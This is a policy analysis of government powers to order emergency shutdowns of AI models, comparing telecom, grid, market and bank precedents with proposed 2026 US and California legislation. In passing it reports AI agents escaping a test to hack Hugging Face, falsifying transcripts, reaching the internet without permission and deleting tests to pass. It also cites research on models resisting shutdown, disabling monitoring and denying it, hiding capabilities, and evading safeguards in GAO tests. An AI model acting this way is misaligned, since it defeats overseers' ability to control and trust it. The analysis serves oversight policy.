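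Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser or an official at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides to suspend phone service. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine and asks a fixed series of questions to determine whether a shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the phone companies in the area, and follows a similar process to restore service. SOP 303 describes the process as voluntary.

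EPIC, a privacy group, asked DHS for SOP 303 in July 2012. DHS first said it couldn't find the document, then released a copy with almost everything blacked out. In 2013, a federal judge ordered DHS to release it, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the order in February 2015. DHS had argued that someone who knew the verification methods could impersonate an official, disable the procedure and use the network to set off a bomb. DHS released a somewhat fuller version in July 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

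DHS has a strong argument for keeping passwords and contact details secret. Its argument is weaker for the questions that officials must answer before a shutdown, though DHS also worried about revealing when it would use the procedure. A law on AI shutdowns could make the criteria public and keep the verification codes secret.

EPIC made its request because BART, the Bay Area's transit agency, had cut mobile service in four San Francisco stations for three hours in August 2011 to disrupt a protest over a police shooting. BART controlled the underground equipment itself, and nothing in EPIC's account suggests that it followed SOP 303. A careful procedure gives little protection if another official can cut service without using it. California later required its public agencies to get a court order before interrupting communications. In an extreme emergency they may act first but must normally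 apply to a court within six hours.

### The "kill switch" bill of 2010

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3480* (2010), the version that left committee, would have let the president declare a "national cyber emergency" when an attack on such infrastructure was underway or imminent. The infrastructure's owners would have had to carry out response plans they had already prepared and obey any further emergency measures immediately. They could have proposed an alternative, but would have had to comply with the original measures until officials approved it.

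The bill required emergency measures to be the "least disruptive means feasible". Officials could not take control of infrastructure, and they could restrict other people's communications passing through it only if nothing else would work. The bill would have protected companies that complied from many lawsuits. The measures would have expired after 30 days unless the president renewed them in writing, and the sponsors said that extending them beyond 120 days would require Congress's approval.

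Critics called the bill an internet kill switch. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs replied in *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) that section 706 already gave the president "nearly unchecked authority" and that the bill would make him far less likely to use it. The bill's emergency power was narrower, but its emergency section didn't repeal section 706, so a president could have used either. The committee's version also barred courts from reviewing which systems the government had designated as critical.

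The committee approved the bill unanimously, but it died when that Congress ended, according to Route Fifty's *Egypt's Internet blackout reignites kill switch debate* (2011). A few weeks later, in late January 2011, Egypt's government cut most of the country off from the internet during mass protests, which made the "kill switch" label much more damaging to any new version of the bill. An engineer who had helped modernise Egypt's network told Route Fifty that the United States would be harder to disconnect because it has more gateways.

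In February 2011 the sponsors introduced a new bill, which said that no federal official had authority to "shut down the Internet", even under section 706, and let owners challenge a designation in court, as Collins explained in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011). It did not pass either. A later Lieberman–Collins bill left out the emergency power but failed to get enough votes to proceed in August 2012, as IAPP's *Cybersecurity bill dies in Senate* (2012) reported. Business groups had objected to its security standards, so fear of a kill switch can't fully explain the failure. Oddly, opponents of the limited emergency power left a much broader existing power in force.

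### India's internet shutdowns

In August 2019 India's government cut phone and internet services in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's autonomy. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, challenged the restrictions. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could shut down the internet completely, but not permanently, and only if the shutdown was necessary and proportionate, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020).

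The government argued that it lacked the technology to block only part of the internet. The Supreme Court of India (2020) answered that accepting this argument would give officials "a free pass" to block the whole internet every time. Anthropic similarly could not apply the June 2026 order to foreign users alone.

The 2017 rules that the court examined already contained several checks. Normally only the top official in the national or a state home department could suspend service. In unavoidable circumstances a less senior official could do so, but the order lapsed unless the top official confirmed it within 24 hours. Each order had to give reasons, and a review committee had to meet within five working days. The committee consisted entirely of senior government officials, so it was a weak check on a decision the government wanted.

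The court also required the authorities to publish their orders. But *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) counted 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024 and found that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders, which makes it hard for people to challenge them in court. Kashmir itself did not get high-speed mobile internet back until February 2021, more than a year after the ruling.

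India had 65 internet shutdowns in 2025 (Aryan, *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally*, 2026), down from 84 in 2024 (Fortune IAS Circle, *Access Now Report*, 2025), but still a lot for an emergency power. Access Now's *One region, half the world's shutdowns* (2026) counted at least 313 worldwide, in 52 countries, the most the campaign group and its partners have ever recorded. India's experience suggests that officials may come to use a shutdown power routinely if it is quick and easy to use, even when the law describes it as exceptional.

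### What happened to built-in wiretaps

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American phone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Regulators extended it to broadband and many internet phone services in 2005. A company employee has to activate each tap, so police cannot switch one on themselves.

In autumn 2024, American officials said that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for China, had broken into several phone companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign government could use that information to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

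Critics of CALEA have long warned that access built for the police will also attract spies. Salt Typhoon supports the warning, but public accounts point mostly to flaws in routers and other ordinary network equipment, rather than the wiretap systems, as the hackers' way in. A Greek case is better evidence that intruders can misuse the wiretap function itself. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly activated it in Vodafone Greece's equipment and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

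A government channel for inspecting or stopping AI models would be at least as attractive to hackers as a wiretap system. Someone who broke into an inspection system could steal secrets, and someone who broke into a remote off switch could take down a service that hospitals were using. CALEA's rule that a company employee must activate each wiretap is worth copying for shutdowns, because the employee can check that an order is genuine before acting on it. The rule would not protect stored records, and it would not help if the company refused to comply.

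The government has also struggled to decide who must secure these systems. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA required phone companies to protect their networks from intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

### Orders to keep the lights on

American emergency powers over electricity are mostly for making companies keep generating, rather than shut down. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a company to produce, deliver or transmit power when a war, a surge in demand, a shortage or another cause creates an emergency. The Secretary doesn't have to hold a hearing first. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days but can be renewed. If the companies involved can't agree on who pays, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides.

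In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open, citing the risk of power shortages that summer. The order had a 90-day limit, but Wright could renew it himself and kept doing so, and the plant was still open in 2026. Its owner put the net cost at about $80 million by the end of September 2025, and FERC let it recover such costs from customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general went to court, arguing that there was no real emergency.

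Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, lets the Energy Secretary order grid companies to take emergency measures for up to 15 days. The president must first declare in writing that a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack is threatening the grid or has already struck it. Each extension needs a new written finding from the president. FERC must arrange for companies to recover substantial costs that were prudent and that their normal prices could not cover. No president appears to have used this power.

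If an AI agent attacked the grid, the Secretary of Energy could use section 215A of the Federal Power Act to make power companies isolate their control systems. The Secretary might also be able to order a utility to cut power to the data centre running the agent, although nobody has tested that reading of the section. The section would not help if the agent attacked hospitals but not the grid.

### Halting trading

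American stock markets halt trading automatically when prices fall sharply. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops on all of them for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the markets for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

Trading halted at the first threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March the index closed down 12%, close to the second threshold. A review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help to cause it.

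China's new system for halting stock trading worked much worse in January 2016. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the system the next day, after four trading days. The two thresholds were so close that investors who had waited through the pause had good reason to sell as soon as it ended. An automatic rule can therefore make an emergency worse if people can see it coming and gain by acting first.

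The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also suspend trading in a single company's shares for up to ten business days, without a hearing, to protect investors. It once kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year through a series of ten-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. The ruling doesn't settle the Campbell case, because the Energy Department's law expressly allows renewals, but it shows that a short time limit can constrain an agency.

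### Closing Silicon Valley Bank

Bank regulators have teams of examiners who monitor each large American bank throughout the year, even when there is no crisis. Many large banks must also write a resolution plan explaining how the authorities could wind them up without interrupting essential services.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, and had filed its first resolution plan in December 2022. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on investments it had sold, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

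The FDIC normally prepares for weeks and takes over a bank after business on a Friday, so it has the weekend to find a buyer. This time it had almost no warning. Insured customers were to get their money by Monday, but about 94% of deposits were above the insurance limit or otherwise uninsured. Many belonged to young companies that needed the money to pay wages. On Sunday the government promised to protect every depositor, and on Monday the FDIC opened a temporary "bridge bank", which kept accounts and payments working until First Citizens bought most of the business two weeks later.

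The examiners had found serious problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. The closure worked much better, because the FDIC had the staff, money and legal power to run a bank on the day it took over. No government body could do the same for a frontier AI developer. The closest equivalent for AI is probably the backup or earlier model that the AI Kill Switch Act mentions.

### Comparing the powers

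| Power | Trigger | Time limit | Protection for people who depend on the service | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, wire | President proclaims war or a threat of war | Six months after the war or threat ends | None required | Proclamation |
| SOP 303 | Officials decide that there is a critical emergency | None known | Officials must ask whether the shutdown is necessary | Most of the procedure is secret |
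| S. 3480 (never enacted) | President declares a cyber emergency | 30 days, renewable | Advance response plans; least disruptive measures | Report to Congress |
| India's 2017 rules | Officials find a public emergency or a threat to public safety | 15 days per order, under a later amendment | Shutdown must be proportionate | Publication required but often neglected |
| Section 202(c) | Energy Secretary finds an electricity emergency | 90 days if it conflicts with environmental law, renewable | The order itself keeps power flowing | Published orders |
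| Section 215A | President identifies an attack or similar threat to the grid | 15 days, renewable | Measures must protect or restore the grid | Notice to Congress |
| Market-wide halt | Automatic, after falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Trading restarts under known rules | Rules known in advance |
| SEC suspension | SEC finds a need to protect investors | Ten business days | Other shares keep trading | Public order |
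| Bank closure | Regulator finds the bank insolvent or out of cash, among other grounds | Permanent | Deposit insurance; a bridge bank | Secret until the closure |

An automatic trigger is quick and hard to abuse, but it needs a number that tracks the danger. Stock exchanges use a price index. Bank regulators have tried to use capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. A 1991 law generally requires them to close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls below 2% of its assets. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered that rule because its official figures left out most of the losses on its investments. AI has no single measure as good as either. Automatic rules could still work for narrow events inside a company, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, if they caused only a short pause while staff investigated.

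Deciding to withdraw a model from millions of people requires human judgement, which makes an expiry date on the decision more important. The Campbell orders suggest that renewal should require more than an official's signature. It could require new evidence, as it now does for the SEC, or someone else's consent, as S. 3480 proposed after 120 days.

Grid law also includes orders to keep part of a service running, an option missing from most discussion of AI shutdowns. If a hospital relied on a model and had no working backup, an authority could stop public access but order the developer to keep serving the hospital under close supervision. The law would have to settle who paid for this, because a developer that expected to lose millions would have more reason to fight the order.

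How much a government should disclose in advance depends on how people would react to a warning. Traders can plan around a halt if they know the rules, but depositors who heard that a bank was about to close would rush to withdraw their money. Criminals using a dangerous model might hurry to finish an attack if they knew the model was going offline in an hour. That could justify keeping an AI order secret until it takes effect, but not keeping the reasons secret for months afterwards, as several Indian states have done.

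## What would the laws proposed in 2026 require?

No American statute clearly lets an official order the shutdown of a dangerous AI model, the way a regulator can close a failing bank. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would create such a power, but they differ on how serious the danger must be and whether an official or a judge should decide. None had become law by the end of November 2026.

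California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have required them to test for specific dangers, particularly if a model cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it too stringent and restrictive, according to *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI*. He now backs a plan that would let the state itself order a shutdown.

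### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would give its powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would exercise them through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

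The U.S. House of Representatives text adds a condition to the thresholds of $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue. The company must offer the technology to others through an API or a hosted service. The revenue must come from that technology, though affiliates' earnings count. A company can qualify by running a product that incorporates another company's model, so Amazon could qualify as well as Anthropic if it earned enough from selling access to Claude. A laboratory that kept a very powerful system for its own use would not qualify.

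The revenue condition may also leave out new models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would not cover the newest and most capable ones until at least the January after their release. A court might instead treat all the Claude models as one technology. The Secretary could also settle the question, because the bill requires a rule updating both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

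Officials writing the rule on shutdown capabilities must consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability, but don't have to require them. If they don't, a company might have no option between suspending some accounts and stopping the model for everyone. Oddly, the bill sets an earlier deadline for the binding rule (90 days) than for CISA's voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown (180 days).

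Unlike the failed British amendment, the bill does not require a company to rehearse a shutdown or let an outsider test it, so the first proper test could come during a real emergency.

### An incident must already have occurred

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Unintended conduct by the system counts as one if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Even if no harm results, an incident is covered if the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor, if it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, or if there is interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down.

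This sets a low threshold for reporting. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent deletes the test that revealed it. Under a literal reading of the law, the agent has pursued an unintended goal, and the company has 15 days to report a covered incident. The Secretary could not reasonably shut down the model for this, because an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". But CISA might receive so many trivial reports that it overlooks a serious one.

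Yet the bill probably would not have allowed the government to act against Fable 5 in June. Amazon's researchers had shown that they could get past the model's safeguards, but not that it had hurt anyone or acted against its operator's wishes. Likewise, if a test found that a model could help someone design a pandemic virus, Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident before acting, even though the bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account that posed a "risk" of one.

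### Orders without an expiry date

Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and telemetry, warn users as far as it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify the company's compliance itself. It would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order, though the bill sets no deadline for this.

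A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and a failure to reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this time, so a model could be offline for a week before its developer received an answer. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. Under general federal law, the court could suspend the order while it considered the case, but the bill does not require it to suspend the order or to rule quickly.

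The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. If a company took three weeks to repair the fault, the 48-hour period for reconsideration would be over, and the order would end only if the Secretary chose to lift it or the court ruled in the company's favour. This seems to be the bill's most serious omission. Even the failed cyber-emergency bill of 2010 had a renewable 30-day limit.

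The department could impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, 25 days of disobedience would cost $500 million, the minimum a company must earn from its technology in a year to be covered. The department would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a penalty. It could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

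The penalties have a loophole for violations caused by a "technical defect", which do not count as violations if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed during an emergency could therefore argue that it had broken no rule, as long as it fixed the switch in that time. Congress presumably would not want this, and could prevent it by excluding emergency orders from the grace period.

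### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company. The unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack would probably count as covered technology if its computing had cost enough, because the definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model.

The attack fits the definition of loss of control fairly well, because OpenAI wanted its agents to exploit software flaws inside a test and they broke into another company instead. It fits the other kinds of incident less well. Nobody died, and there is no public estimate of damage near $100 million. Agents falsified some of their transcripts, but it is unclear whether that concealed anything from a monitor.

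The bill's exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" might cover the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Homeland Security could argue that the break-in was not part of the test, and that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still trying to score well on the test. The wording gives OpenAI some support, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, which suggests that "other" structured testing need not be controlled. A court might still reject an interpretation that excluded the incident the sponsors were responding to.

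The bill might have been more useful in late May, when OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. This apparently happened during training, which is not obviously a form of structured testing. If the behaviour was a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about mid-June, a month before the attack.

By contrast, a report on the attack would have helped little. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. By then, it had already stopped the research model voluntarily. An order could still have helped in late July, because the department would have had to verify the shutdown. OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of the model until 29 July, and an outside inspector might have found it sooner.

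Congress could remove much of the doubt by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test. Developers could then provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report every result, but they would still have to report an agent that attacked a real company.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model before any harm occurred if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. According to Policy Gradients, the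 bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

The emergency power covers every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever the developer earns. It also covers development and internal use, with no general exclusion for testing, so Commerce could have acted against OpenAI's unreleased model in July, but only with evidence that the agents might soon do far more damage than they did at Hugging Face.

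The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two kinds of order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but would first have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

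Every order would have to describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the restriction. The Secretary would have to lift the restriction once those conditions were met or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. An order could also be narrow. For example, Commerce could forbid a model's public use only while a particular safeguard was missing, which would have suited the Fable dispute much better than a ban on foreigners.

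These protections are much stronger than those in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the developer would have to wait longer for a court to review an order. It could request a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and Commerce would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. Commerce would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, though its own officer could preside. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse, the developer might lose 45 days of business without a court deciding whether the order had been justified.

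An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer keep the model running, including a cloud company with its own copy. It would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. But it would probably not bind a stranger who had downloaded an open-weight model, because that person would not be acting together with the developer. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

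The largest developers would also have to hire government-licensed verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), verifiers could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so a smaller company could receive an emergency order without having had a verifier.

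The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to do so by other means. This would make the June order harder to repeat, but the Commerce Department could still do it by again citing a different reason, such as the risk from foreign military intelligence.

### Anthropic's draft

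In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Its harm thresholds are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they are a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

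The main difference is who can suspend a model. Commerce could not do so itself, even if it was certain of the danger, and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend the model at all. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend a model without first asking a judge and keep most challenges out of court for up to 45 days.

Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement. In June it lost two models for more than two weeks because of a letter that no judge had approved. Under its draft, Commerce would presumably have had to persuade a judge that Fable 5 posed a billion-dollar risk, while Anthropic was saying the known vulnerabilities were minor. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also points out that the bill would regulate the company that wrote it.

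But two members of Congress had already proposed nearly identical thresholds, so they are not proof that Anthropic was serving its own interests. Anthropic would also accept new duties for developers, who would have to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and would have 72 hours to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. The draft builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts, that framework covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion.

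Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. Commerce might still be able to use the power, because the draft requires a risk of such harm rather than the harm itself. But the lack of such incidents suggests that the government would be asking a judge to act on a forecast with few earlier cases to support it.

The evaluators' independence is a weaker point. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, developers could pay them directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even then, an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient.

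Anthropic also wrote to Governor Newsom on 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes court blocks for risky AI models* reports that the company wanted California officials to go to court to block dangerous models, and opposed requiring built-in kill switches. It preferred targeted measures, such as stopping one agent or cutting off one client. Such measures make sense when a single customer is misusing a model, but they would have been a poor response in July, when about 700 agents took part in the attack and OpenAI had to stop whole groups of machines.

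### California's plan

California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown and that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can carry one out. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the report with advice from Governor Newsom's expert panel, which did not follow Anthropic's recommendations.

According to UA.News, the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before it could issue an order. It would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety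 guidance. None of the federal proposals described so far appears to require a similar review after each order.

The developer would have to act first, under its own containment plan. Al Bayan reports that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger. In July, OpenAI began halting its hacking tests the day it noticed the suspicious activity, so California would have had little reason to issue an order unless it knew that OpenAI's staff had missed something.

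The report proposes cutting California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, with a 24-hour deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensed auditors would also continuously assess the largest developers and send the state their unredacted findings.

CalMatters reports that California would consider choosing the auditors itself. Rif Saurous of METR, which does such audits, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Having the state assign them would reduce that pressure more than the payment rule in Anthropic's draft would.

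The plan would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. UA.News describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models, a difference that would matter a great deal to small firms.

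Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on the necessary legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Congress could also block part of the plan. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It does not list emergency shutdowns, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the audits and reports it would need to decide when to use that power.

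### Other proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would leave the states more freedom by setting minimum federal rules and letting states adopt stronger ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bill on 19 November, while they were still seeking advice on its wording. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and civil penalties for violations.

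Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, under the bill, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. A power to block releases would do little about a model that became dangerous after release, unless the final text covered models already in use.

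The Sanders–Casar bill, with its compulsory federal authorisation and its power to render a system inoperative, would go furthest.

| Proposal | Coverage | Trigger | Who decides | Inspection | Review and duration | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems with over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million from them | An incident that has already occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | Subpoenas; checks after an order | 48-hour petition and D.C. Circuit review; no expiry date | In a House committee on 26 November |
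| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Licensed verifiers at the largest developers | Hearing, then court; up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Introduced in the House in July |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Registered outside evaluators | A judge rules before any suspension | Private draft in early November |
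| California's plan | Developers of advanced models | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control, if the company fails to act | State officials | Licensed auditors who report to the state | Immediate effect; a court may suspend it; ends when the danger passes | Recommendations published in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Outside checks | Due process promised; wording still to come | Outline released on 19 November |
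| Senate draft | The most advanced models | A finding that a model is unsafe to release | Federal government | Senators disagree over who should test | Challenge in federal court | No published text in mid-September; no progress reported since |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced models | Danger from a system | A new federal department | Authorisation required | Can be permanent | In committee |

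## What evidence should justify an emergency order?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a model only after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let them act on a risk. Lawmakers can choose among three triggers for an order: harm a system has done, behaviour somebody has observed, and a dangerous capability testers have found. Evidence of harm is the most convincing of the three, but it comes last, so an order that waits for it can prevent the least harm.

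### Harm, behaviour and capability

If officials issue an emergency order after an agent has caused harm, such as blacking out a city, they don't have to argue about whether it could. But the order can only prevent further harm, and an attack may be over before they act. OpenAI's agents, for example, finished their attack on Hugging Face in about three days. The order may also be unnecessary, because the developer may have fixed the fault by then.

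Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks existing institutions can stop a system once its harm is visible. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), he finds them much weaker against small harms that add up before anyone intervenes, and against catastrophes that unfold too fast for an agency to build a record. He had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. The models may have misjudged some cases, and the database includes incidents involving deepfakes and biased risk scores, so the figure is weak evidence of how often officials would miss a catastrophe.

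An emergency order based on how an AI system behaves can come before the system does damage. In late May, weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. But many kinds of bad behaviour are common and do no damage. Perez cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat. If every model does something, seeing one model do it is weak evidence that the model is unusually dangerous.

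The measured rates of shutdown resistance also depend heavily on the test. In one experiment that Perez describes, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. In another, which used realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. He concludes that such experiments show what models can do, but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

A trigger based on a model's behaviour can also miss dangers. Models in experiments have disabled their monitoring and then denied it. Others get into trouble through small steps that each look sensible. In one study, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. An agent may take four steps in under a minute, which could be enough time for a program to pause it but not for an official to sign an order.

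Capability tests can give the earliest warning, before anyone has used the dangerous ability. But a model's ability to help with an attack doesn't mean that an attack is coming. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes covert tests that Congress's audit office ran on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Investigators sought help with a bombing from two of the platforms and with an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. They met some resistance on all four, such as refused requests or suspended accounts, but got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

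The GAO's finding is good evidence that people can get past the safeguards, but it would be poor grounds for a shutdown. The GAO ran one test on each platform and agreed with Anthropic that this was too few to be statistically significant or to compare the platforms. Its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so it is unclear how much the models added to what a determined person could have found without them. An authority that treated the finding as sufficient grounds would have had to take all four platforms offline.

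Capability tests can also miss a real danger because models can deliberately fail them. Perez mentions a demonstration in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the user gave a password.

### When is a stop worth its cost?

Officials can weigh all three kinds of evidence in the same way. A temporary stop is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

**p × e × H > C**

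Here p is the probability that the danger is real, e is the share of the harm that a stop would prevent, H is the total harm and C is the cost of stopping. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test for negligence in 1947, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the injury. Dividing both sides by e × H gives the probability that officials need before they act:

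**p > C ÷ (e × H)**

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model might cause $10 billion of harm, a stop would prevent half of it, and each day offline costs users and the developer $100 million. If the danger is real, the stop prevents $5 billion of harm. If the developer needs three days to repair the fault, the stop costs $300 million, which is 6% of $5 billion, so officials should order it if they think the chance of real danger is above 6%. If the repair takes five days, the threshold rises to 10%. For a nineteen-day stop, the length of Fable 5's, it would be 38%.

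The rule also shows why the three triggers lead to different mistakes. After serious harm, p is close to 100%, but e may be small because most of the damage has already been done. When a test finds a capability, e may be large while p is low. But e can be close to zero if people can switch to another model with the same capability. Anthropic claimed this was true of the exploit behind the Fable order.

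### How much does one alarm prove?

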